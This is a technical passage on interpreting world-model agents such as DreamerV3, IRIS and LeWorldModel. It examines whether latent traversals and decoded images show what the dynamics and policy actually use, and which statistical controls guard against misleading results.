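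In Lu and colleagues' DreamerV3 example, the ball stayed visible and bounced off the bat when they used the added loss. They also trained new policies using only images from the frozen models. In the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21, these policies averaged −13.4 with the added loss and −19.2 without it. This gain is uncertain because they tried three weights for the added loss and chose the best by the same score. The other two weights both gave −21.0, worse than no added loss. The result makes it plausible that the ordinary loss puts too little emphasis on the ball, but the benefit of the added loss depends on its weight.

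Earlier researchers had seen the same problem in other tasks. *Dreaming* (2020) calls it "object vanishing" and reports that the original Dreamer failed to reconstruct small or thin objects in their correct positions. *MuDreamer* mentions it for the ball in Cup Catch, a task in which the agent swings a ball into a cup. *IntPhys 2* (2025) reports that Cosmos, a video model, stopped reconstructing a ball properly after a few frames, although the ball was still visible in the input. The paper speculates that the ball's small size was the cause.

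The latent state may lose small objects too. In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) shrank the important objects in five control tasks, in one case to a twelfth of their original size. Their decoder-free variant of DreamerV3 did much better on these tasks than DreamerV3. This suggests that training on reconstruction can leave small objects poorly represented in the latent state, although the two agents also ran on different code.

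However, the DreamerV3 agent that Lu and colleagues trained scored −5.5 in real Pong, while random play scores about −20.7. Its policy receives only the latent state, so that state almost certainly contained some information about the ball.

If the decoder leaves out the ball, a variable that controls only the ball produces a blank difference map, just as an unused variable does. A variable that controls both the ball and the bat would appear to control only the bat. So a poor decoder can make a model's variables look better separated than they are.

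To check whether the decoder omits a ball that the latent state encodes, the observer can train a small network to predict the ball's position from the latent state. If the network succeeds on states whose decoded images have no ball, the decoder is omitting information that the state contains. The observer can then train a second decoder on the frozen latent states, with extra weight on the ball, and repeat the traversal. The new images would help show what the latent state contains, but not how the original decoder responds.

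### Can people judge a model from its traversals?

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could rebuild a target image by changing a generative model's latent variables. Participants saw a starting image and a target, both produced by the model. They changed the variables with sliders, or with buttons for categorical variables, and the starting image updated immediately. They succeeded when the two images agreed by at least 90%, and could skip a target after 30 seconds of active work.

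In a simpler task with static images, participants saw an image and guessed whether one of its latent variables had a low, medium or high value, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. To help them, one version showed traversals of that variable in five rows of seven images, and another showed groups of example images with low, medium and high values.

The main study had 90 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, with 15 for each combination of task version and dataset. The datasets were dSprites, which contains simple shapes, and Sinelines, which contains curves made by adding a line to a sine wave. Each participant worked with three models, each with five latent variables: an autoencoder whose variables were heavily mixed, a partly disentangled VAE, and a model whose variables were the true features.

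| Task | Autoencoder | VAE | True features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets rebuilt, dSprites | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| Targets rebuilt, Sinelines | 34% | 63% | 83% |
| Correct guesses from traversals, dSprites | 56% | 73% | 60% |
| Correct guesses from examples, dSprites | 61% | 76% | 75% |
| Correct guesses from examples, Sinelines | 81% | 67% | 65% |

The task of rebuilding targets clearly distinguished the mixed model from the model with the true features, but the task of guessing from traversals did not. On dSprites, participants who saw traversals were about equally confident with both models (3.45 and 3.44 out of 5). On Sinelines, participants rated the traversal task easier with the mixed model.

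In a small pilot study where participants explained their thinking aloud, they matched pictures in the static tasks without working out what a variable meant. With traversals, the online participants struggled to judge a shape's horizontal position because it moved in the same direction as the row of images, but they were almost always right about its vertical position. For a Dreamer traversal, switching between the base image and the altered image in the same place on the screen would avoid this problem.

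These results are a good reason not to treat an observer's confidence as evidence that a model separates its features. They don't show that people can't read a Dreamer traversal, because Ross and colleagues designed the static task to be a weak comparison, and participants had to give a variable's value rather than say what the variable represents.

A second study tested only the rebuilding task, with handwritten digits and 105 participants. People rebuilt 73% of targets with a model that had a categorical variable for the digit and was trained with labels, and 38% with an ordinary autoencoder. In a separate session, ten people thought aloud while doing the task, and eight complained that the agreement score didn't match how similar the images looked. That score was based on the same black-and-white comparison as the last measure in the pixel table.

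A similar test for Dreamer could use two categorical latents sampled from the prior with the same $h$. The participant would try to turn one decoded image into the other, using a set of buttons for each variable that differs. If people learn what the variables do from traversals, those who first studied correctly labeled traversals should need fewer changes than those who studied traversals with the variables' names scrambled.

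### Choosing among 992 images

If a detector wrongly reports a moved ball in 1% of the images where the ball hasn't moved, it will flag about ten of the 992 altered images even if none of them moves the ball. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags none is about 1 in 21,000. Showing only those ten images could make it seem that the model has variables for the ball.

False positives remain a problem even when some changes have real effects. If 20 of the changes move the ball and the detector finds 80% of them, it flags 16 real movements and about 10 false ones, so 38% of the flagged images are false positives.

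The observer should choose the base states at random, from different episodes, before decoding anything. Otherwise, the observer can easily keep trying base states until one makes a variable's effect look clear. The results should also cover every variable, because finding three clear effects among 32 tested variables means something different from finding three among three.

Whoever labels the images shouldn't know which category produced them. Someone who has seen category 7 raise the bat in two images will tend to see the bat higher in the third too. A script can hide the category numbers, mix images from different variables and add some unaltered base images. The share of unaltered images labeled with a change, such as "bat higher", shows how often the person reports a change that isn't there.

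The observer then tests each label as a prediction on new base states. Suppose the label is "category 7 puts the bat at the top", and this happens in 15 of 20 new base states. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, the observer shuffles the category numbers among the images of that variable, separately for each base state. If the bat is at the top in a quarter of all the images, a shuffled category 7 puts it there about 5 times in 20. If the base states are independent, the probability of 15 or more successes by chance is about 4 in a million. Even if the observer had tested 992 such labels, the chance of one or more false successes this strong would be about 0.4%. Ross and colleagues made the same kind of allowance for their 435 statistical tests by lowering their significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.00011.

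Repeating the test from new base states exposes random errors but not systematic ones. If category 7 always adds a smudge that the detector misclassifies as a ball, the false result will recur. Looking at the images or using a different kind of detector could reveal the error.

An untrained model provides another control. Zhang used an untrained model and shuffled labels when testing whether IRIS's internal states contain the ball's horizontal position in Breakout. The $R^2$ was 0.85 for the trained model, −1.21 for the untrained one and −0.51 with shuffled labels.

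A completely untrained model is a weak control for a traversal because its decoder doesn't produce game screens. A stronger control trains only the decoder and leaves the encoder and dynamics untrained. Its images can look like the game, and some categories may have clear effects because even a random encoder responds differently to different screens. If the fully trained model's labels are no more accurate on new base states than this control's, the traversal gives no evidence that training the encoder and dynamics made the variables more meaningful.

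## Does a change in the decoded image show what the dynamics and the policy use?

The label "category 7 puts the bat at the top" describes only the decoder, even if it holds on new base states and does better than every control. A Dreamer agent doesn't run the decoder when it plays, so changing the category could move the bat in the image without affecting the agent's actions or predictions.

### Where the latent state goes

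In DreamerV3, six networks take the pair $(h_t, z_t)$ as input:

| Network | Output | Where it takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | The image | World-model training |
| Reward head | The predicted reward | World-model training and imagination |
| Continuation head | The probability that the episode goes on | World-model training and imagination |
| Recurrent network, which also takes the action | The next recurrent state, $h_{t+1}$ | World-model training, imagination and play |
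| Actor | The probability of each action | Imagination and play |
| Critic | The expected future reward | Training of the actor and critic |

A traversal tests only the decoder. Each of the other networks has its own weights for $z$. If a network begins with a linear layer, switching variable $i$ from category $k_0$ to $k$ changes the output of that layer by

$$w_{i,k} - w_{i,k_0}$$

where $w_{i,k}$ is that network's column of weights for category $k$ of variable $i$. The two columns can differ in the decoder and be identical in the actor, or the reverse. In DreamerV2, the world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn, so their gradients don't shape the latent state at all.

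Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3 samples each action directly from the actor, without planning ahead, so the prior and the reward head play no part in choosing actions during play. They affected the actor earlier, when it trained on imagined states and predicted rewards. A variable may have mattered a great deal to that training even if changing it now does not change the actor's output.

The decoder and the actor also train on different states. Because the actor trains largely on imagined states, an altered state that the prior sometimes produces but the encoder never does may appear in the actor's training but not in the decoder's. The decoder can then produce a strange image from that state while the actor outputs an ordinary action.

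### When the image and the action come apart

In Pong, a variable might record the score. Switching its category would then change a 3 at the top of the decoded image to a 4, but a good actor would give every action the same probability as before, because where the bat should go depends on the ball. The critic's value estimate might change slightly, because a game ends at 21 points and there is no reward after that.

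Conversely, a variable can matter to the policy without changing the decoded image. An example is a variable that records whether the ball is moving up or down after a bounce. A single frame shows the ball's position but not its direction, so the decoder's output need not change with the variable. The actor's output should change, because the bat has to move differently. The code may well contain the direction even though reconstructing the current image doesn't require it, since $z_t$ feeds into $h_{t+1}$ and so helps the model reconstruct later frames.

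The decoder can also leave out an object that the policy responds to. The ball disappeared from the DreamerV3 agent's decoded Pong predictions, but the agent still played far better than chance.

Both made-up cases depend on the base state. When the ball is moving away from the player, several bat movements are equally good, and the actor may not respond even to a change in the ball's position. An edit can also leave the current action unchanged but change a later one through $h$. An observer therefore needs to test varied base states and more than one time step before concluding that a policy ignores a variable.

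### How far reconstruction shapes the latent state

The ablations of DreamerV2's image and reward gradients, described earlier, help explain why the information in the decoder's output overlaps with what the policy needs but isn't identical to it. Hafner and colleagues' preferred measure takes each game's score as a share of the human world record, caps it at 1 and averages over the 55 games. The full agent scored 0.25. It scored 0.24 when reward gradients couldn't shape the latent state, and 0.01 when image gradients couldn't. Learning to reconstruct the screen was therefore enough to put most of the information the policy needed into the latent state.

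DreamerV3 shows the same pattern on 14 tasks. Comparing runs without reconstruction gradients with runs without reward and value prediction gradients showed that performance depended mostly on reconstruction.

These results support looking at decoded images, since much of what the policy needs is visible on the screen, but they don't show which visible features the policy uses. Training for reconstruction makes the latent state record the score display, the background and every brick, whether or not they matter for the next action. As the latent state captures more of the screen, more of the changes in the decoded image may therefore be irrelevant to the policy.

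The ablations also do not show that good play requires reconstruction. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026), a blog post, introduces Dreamer-CDP, a Dreamer variant that predicts compact internal representations instead of pixels. The lab reports that Dreamer-CDP closes the performance gap left by earlier variants without reconstruction. The lab was motivated partly by the concern that reconstruction can draw a model towards visually rich details irrelevant to the task.

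### Extending the traversal to the other outputs

An observer can make the same edit as in a traversal and record what every network does with it:

1. Take a base state $(h, z)$ from recorded play, and make the altered code $z'$ by switching variable $i$ to category $k$.
2. Decode both states, as before.
3. Give both states to the actor and compare the action probabilities.
4. Give both to the critic, the reward head and the continuation head, and record the differences.
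5. Compute the next recurrent state from each, using the same action, and compare the priors that follow.
6. Continue both runs in imagination for, say, 15 steps with one fixed list of actions and the same random numbers. Record the predicted rewards and the decoded images.
7. Repeat step 6, but let the actor choose the actions in each run.
8. Repeat everything for other edits of similar prior probability, and for other base states.

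For discrete actions, a convenient measure of the actor's response is

$$\Delta_\pi = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \big|\, \pi(a \mid h, z') - \pi(a \mid h, z) \,\big|$$

which is 0 when the probabilities are the same and 1 when the two states lead to entirely different actions. Comparing only the most probable action would miss a drop from 95% to 55%.

Rewards differ in size from game to game, so the change in the critic's value needs a scale. DreamerV3 already uses one to train the actor: it divides returns by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, or by 1 if that range is less than 1. Dividing the change in the critic's value by the same number shows how large the change is on the scale used to train the actor.

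As in the search for donor states, comparing the priors is easier than comparing the recurrent states directly. The total difference between the priors is the sum of the KL divergences for the separate variables.

The fixed actions in step 6 isolate the dynamics. If the altered run in Pong shows the ball going down instead of up, the edit changed the model's prediction as well as the picture. Step 7 adds the policy's reactions, so the two runs may diverge much more.

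Software often samples a category by drawing one number between 0 and 1 and comparing it with the cumulative probabilities. Sharing that number between the two runs of a paired comparison works badly. Suppose an edit changes the probabilities of four categories from (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2). With a draw of 0.45, the unaltered run gets category 3 and the altered run gets category 2, although both still have probability 0.3. A better method adds Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each probability and picks the category with the largest sum. If both runs use the same noise, the altered run can switch only to a category whose probability has grown relative to that of the old one.

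The unaltered run is essential because predictions drift even without an edit. *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating* (2022) gave DreamerV2 15 frames of a task with colored objects and then generated five predictions of the next 35 frames, all with the same actions. The model distorted the objects' shapes and changed their colors. Someone who saw a block change color 30 steps after an edit could easily mistake drift for an effect of the edit. A few more unaltered runs with different random numbers would show how much variation to expect.

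The comparison edits should change the code's prior probability by about the same factor as the tested edit, for example within a factor of two, because an improbable category may disturb every network simply by being unusual. Suppose the tested edit shifts the action probabilities by 0.30. If 20 of 40 comparison edits shift them by at least as much, the shift is not unusual. If only one does, the tested edit ranks second among 41, and it would rank that high by chance about 5% of the time.

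In DreamerV3, many categories have the minimum probability set by the uniform mixture, so the observer should compare an edit to one of them with edits to others at that minimum. The observer can also compare edits that change the image by the same amount, to see whether the actor responds more to this variable than to others with an equally visible effect.

An altered state still has to pass the earlier checks for realism before a large response counts as evidence about ordinary play.

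### Software for the extended test

*WorldModelLens*, a toolkit by Challagundla and colleagues, has most of the parts needed for this test, including the overwriting and replay described earlier. Each model must provide four functions, which encode an observation, advance the state, start a new sequence and sample the latent. Each model also lists its other networks. The adapters for DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 list a decoder, a reward head, a continuation head, an actor and a critic, which cover every output in the test.

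For experiments that restore a value from an earlier run, the toolkit reports a recovery rate:

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $m$ is any output of interest, measured in a normal run (clean), a run on a changed input (corrupted), and a run on the changed input with one internal value restored (patched). The toolkit limits the result to between 0 and 1, which hides edits that overshoot or push the output the wrong way. The raw values are therefore more useful for a traversal.

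In the demonstration on I-JEPA, Challagundla and colleagues compared the image patches that the model's attention weighted most heavily with those that ranked highest on a gradient-based measure of importance. Agreement was weak, and in three of the four layers they couldn't distinguish it from zero. The result shows that the recording functions work, but I-JEPA has no actor or reward head, so the demonstration tested none of the paths from $z$ to an action.

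The toolkit's speed shouldn't be an obstacle. It raised the time per step from 202.5 to 227.4 milliseconds, or to 1,360 when recording every internal value. Challagundla and colleagues describe the software as an early version, and some of its adapters rebuild an architecture instead of loading the published weights, so an observer should first check that the adapted model reproduces the original agent's actions.

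### Steering the predictions of IRIS

Zhang tested whether a world model's predictions depend on the information that a linear predictor can find in it. The study covers IRIS and DIAMOND, the agent that predicts frames by removing noise, in Breakout and Pong. These are the best $R^2$ values of the linear predictors:

| Feature | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, ball's horizontal position | 0.85 | 0.81 |
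| Breakout, ball's vertical position | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Breakout, bat's position | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Pong, ball's position | 0.97 | 0.98 |

In IRIS, the encoder's output already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, before the transformer processed it. High scores inside the transformer could therefore simply mean that it passes this information along.

To test for use, Zhang shifted the transformer's internal state $s$ at layer 5 along the direction $\hat{w}$ that the linear predictor had found:

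$$s' = s + \alpha \hat{w}$$

Zhang then measured the KL divergence between the original and the new predictions of the next token. Across different values of $\alpha$, the size of the shift and the size of the change had a correlation of at least 0.96 for every feature. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

The correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion, because almost any direction would produce it. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift:

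$$\text{KL} \approx c\,\alpha^2$$

The constant $c$ depends on the direction and may be tiny, but it doesn't affect the correlation between $|\alpha|$ and $c\,\alpha^2$. If the shifts are evenly spread from zero to some maximum, that correlation is $\sqrt{15}/4$, or about 0.97, which is almost exactly what Zhang found. The changes were indeed small, with divergences of 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the bat at $\alpha = 40$.

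The steering experiment needs a control that shifts the state by the same distance in random directions and compares the sizes of the changes. Zhang reports none, and the untrained model and shuffled labels were controls only for the linear predictors. The 16-fold difference between the bat and the ball is more informative than the correlations because both shifts had the same length. But the KL divergence measures only how much the predictions changed. Decoding the predicted tokens would help show whether the predicted position of the bat moved.

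Zhang also replaced each of IRIS's 16 tokens in Breakout with zeros, an average or a random codebook entry. The three methods ranked the tokens in nearly the same order, with rank correlations above 0.92. Replacing token 0, in the region of the score and bricks, had the largest effect and changed about half of the predicted tokens. This is better evidence of what the dynamics use, because it compares interventions at different positions.

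Zhang's suggestion that the tokens showing moving objects matter most is less clearly supported. In Breakout, the damage had a correlation of about 0.56 with distance from the ball, which, taken literally, means that tokens farther from the ball mattered more.

### Small circuits in DreamerV3

Sobotka's memory study gives more direct evidence about the policy because it measured the agent's behavior. The study edited the agent using the small subnetworks described earlier, which contain as little as 0.16% of DreamerV3's parameters. Gradient-based changes to the model produced the intended change in behavior with an average success rate of 90%. The subnetworks also appeared early in training, and switching off all parameters outside them improved agents that had not finished training.

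A successful edit to behavior is stronger evidence of use than a change in a decoded image. However, the edit changes the agent's parameters and so affects every state, while a traversal changes one variable in one state. Full task performance from so few parameters also shows that a small circuit is sufficient, but not that the complete agent relies on it alone. If two parts of the network can each perform the task, the search may find either one. Removing the circuit from the complete agent and measuring the loss of performance would help to show how much the agent relies on it.

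An observer could combine the two methods by checking which categorical variables still have connections inside the extracted circuit. A variable with no connections there can't affect the circuit's actions, however much it changes the image.

### High reward with inaccurate predictions

An agent can also act well while its world model predicts badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks (Pendulum, CartPole and Reacher). Neither TD-MPC2 nor LeWorldModel has a decoder, and of the two, only TD-MPC2 learns from rewards.

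Their measure, latent rollout consistency, compares two latent states at the same moment. The model predicts one of them from the start of the episode using only the actions, and infers the other from the real observations:

$$\text{LRC}(H) = R^2\big(z_H,\; \hat{z}_H\big)$$

Here $z_H$ is the inferred latent after $H$ steps and $\hat{z}_H$ is the predicted one. A perfect model scores 100% at every $H$. The measure doesn't use a decoder, so a poorly decoded image can't distort it.

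DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards in some cases where this score was low. In CartPole, DreamerV3 scored 95.2% after 10 steps when given the true physical state, but 63.8% when given images. TD-MPC2 scored 29.6% from images.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training may allow task-specific shortcuts, or that the policy and value networks may themselves hold predictive information that makes up for poor dynamics. To test this, they removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planned with its frozen dynamics alone. Models with accurate predictions did as well as before. In Pendulum and CartPole from images, where the score was near zero, the reward dropped sharply. This is good evidence that TD-MPC2's other networks had been compensating for poor dynamics, but Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider didn't run the same test on DreamerV3.

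DreamerV3 handles poor long predictions more simply. During play, the encoder uses each new screen to correct $z$, so the actor never has to rely on a 30-step forecast.

The evaluation used episodes from a random policy, so some of DreamerV3's errors may come from situations that are rare in its own play. The tasks are deterministic and have continuous actions, unlike most Atari games. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples, not as proof that all such models fail this way.

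An image decoded just after the encoder has received a screen can be accurate even when the model's forecast from the same state is poor, so an accurate image does not establish that the decoded latent is the agent's picture of the world. Separately trained predictors recovered positions from the latent states with errors of 0–7% in most conditions, but their errors for velocities were 3–22%. On this scale, 100% is the error with shuffled data. A still image shows positions but not velocities, so it shows the part of the state that these models represent best.

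The policy can also change while the world model stays much the same. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* studies DreamerV3-type agents that learned several grid-world tasks in turn. The world model retained information about old tasks, including their rewards and dynamics, but the actor's behavior on them collapsed. With the world model frozen, training the actor by reinforcement learning in imagination did not restore a lost skill in any of three runs, while training it to imitate the best imagined sequences did so in all three.

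Three runs are limited evidence, but if a world model keeps what it learned about an old task, its traversals could look the same before and after the agent forgets how to perform that task.

### Decoders fitted after training

Some world models have no decoder, so researchers train one later to see what the latent states contain. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train an encoder and a predictor with only two loss terms:

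$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The first loss term makes the next latent predictable. The second, SIGReg, pushes the latents in a batch, $Z$, towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction, which prevents the model from giving every image the same latent. To act, the model searches for actions whose predicted final latent is close to a goal image's latent. Neither training nor planning uses image reconstruction.

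*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) trains a decoder on frozen LeWorldModel latents and shows its reconstruction of the same held-out image at several stages of training. The reconstruction becomes steadily more accurate, although the latent never changes. A blurred picture may therefore mean only that the decoder needs more training.

The decoder can also reveal information that the model hardly uses. Suppose one latent number records the position of an arm and varies by about 1, while another records the color of a lamp and varies by about 0.01. A decoder can multiply the second number by 100 and draw the lamp perfectly. But a typical difference in the lamp adds only about 0.0001 to the squared distance that guides planning, while a typical difference in the arm adds about 1. SIGReg makes such unequal variation across directions less likely, but a feature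 can still account for a small part of the variation along one direction.

The opposite error is to assume that the latent contains details that the decoder supplies. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) stack several LeWorldModel-type models, with each level predicting further ahead than the one below. They fit decoders to the frozen latents of each level, for visualization only. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, images decoded from higher levels still show the maze layout and the robot's position, but its leg positions become less distinct. They take this to mean that the higher levels retain the layout and the robot's position.

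Separate predictors, trained to recover the robot's position from the latents, confirm that the latents encode that position. The evidence that they also encode the maze's layout is weaker, because the background is fixed and a decoder could learn to draw the right part of the maze from the robot's position alone.

Another of their environments shows when this can't happen. It has four rooms, and each door is open or closed at random in every episode. A decoder can learn from its training images where the walls are, but not whether a door is open in a given episode. If the latent lacked that information, a decoder trained on squared error would draw the door as a blend of open and closed. Features that vary independently of everything else are therefore the best test of what a latent contains.

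Information that can be read from a model may also be hard to change on its own. *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, a personal blog post by orikabeli, describes edits to LeWorldModel's encoder in a task where an arm pushes a block. The author checked each edit with a decoder and with small networks that estimated the positions of the arm and block, all trained after the world model. A linear predictor recovered the block's horizontal position from the encoder's first layer with an $R^2$ of 0.73, but edits had selective effects only from about the tenth of its 12 layers.

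Some edits moved the arm with fairly little other change, but none moved the block without moving the arm nearly as much. The author suspects this is because, in the training data, the block moves only when the arm does. The networks used to check the edits were trained on similar data, so they may have learned the same association. The evaluation also used only ten frames.

The author did not run the predictor on the edited latents, so these edits show what the fitted networks detect but not how the model uses it. Testing that would require passing each edited latent to the predictor, letting the planner choose actions towards a fixed goal, and comparing them with the actions it chooses from the unedited latent.
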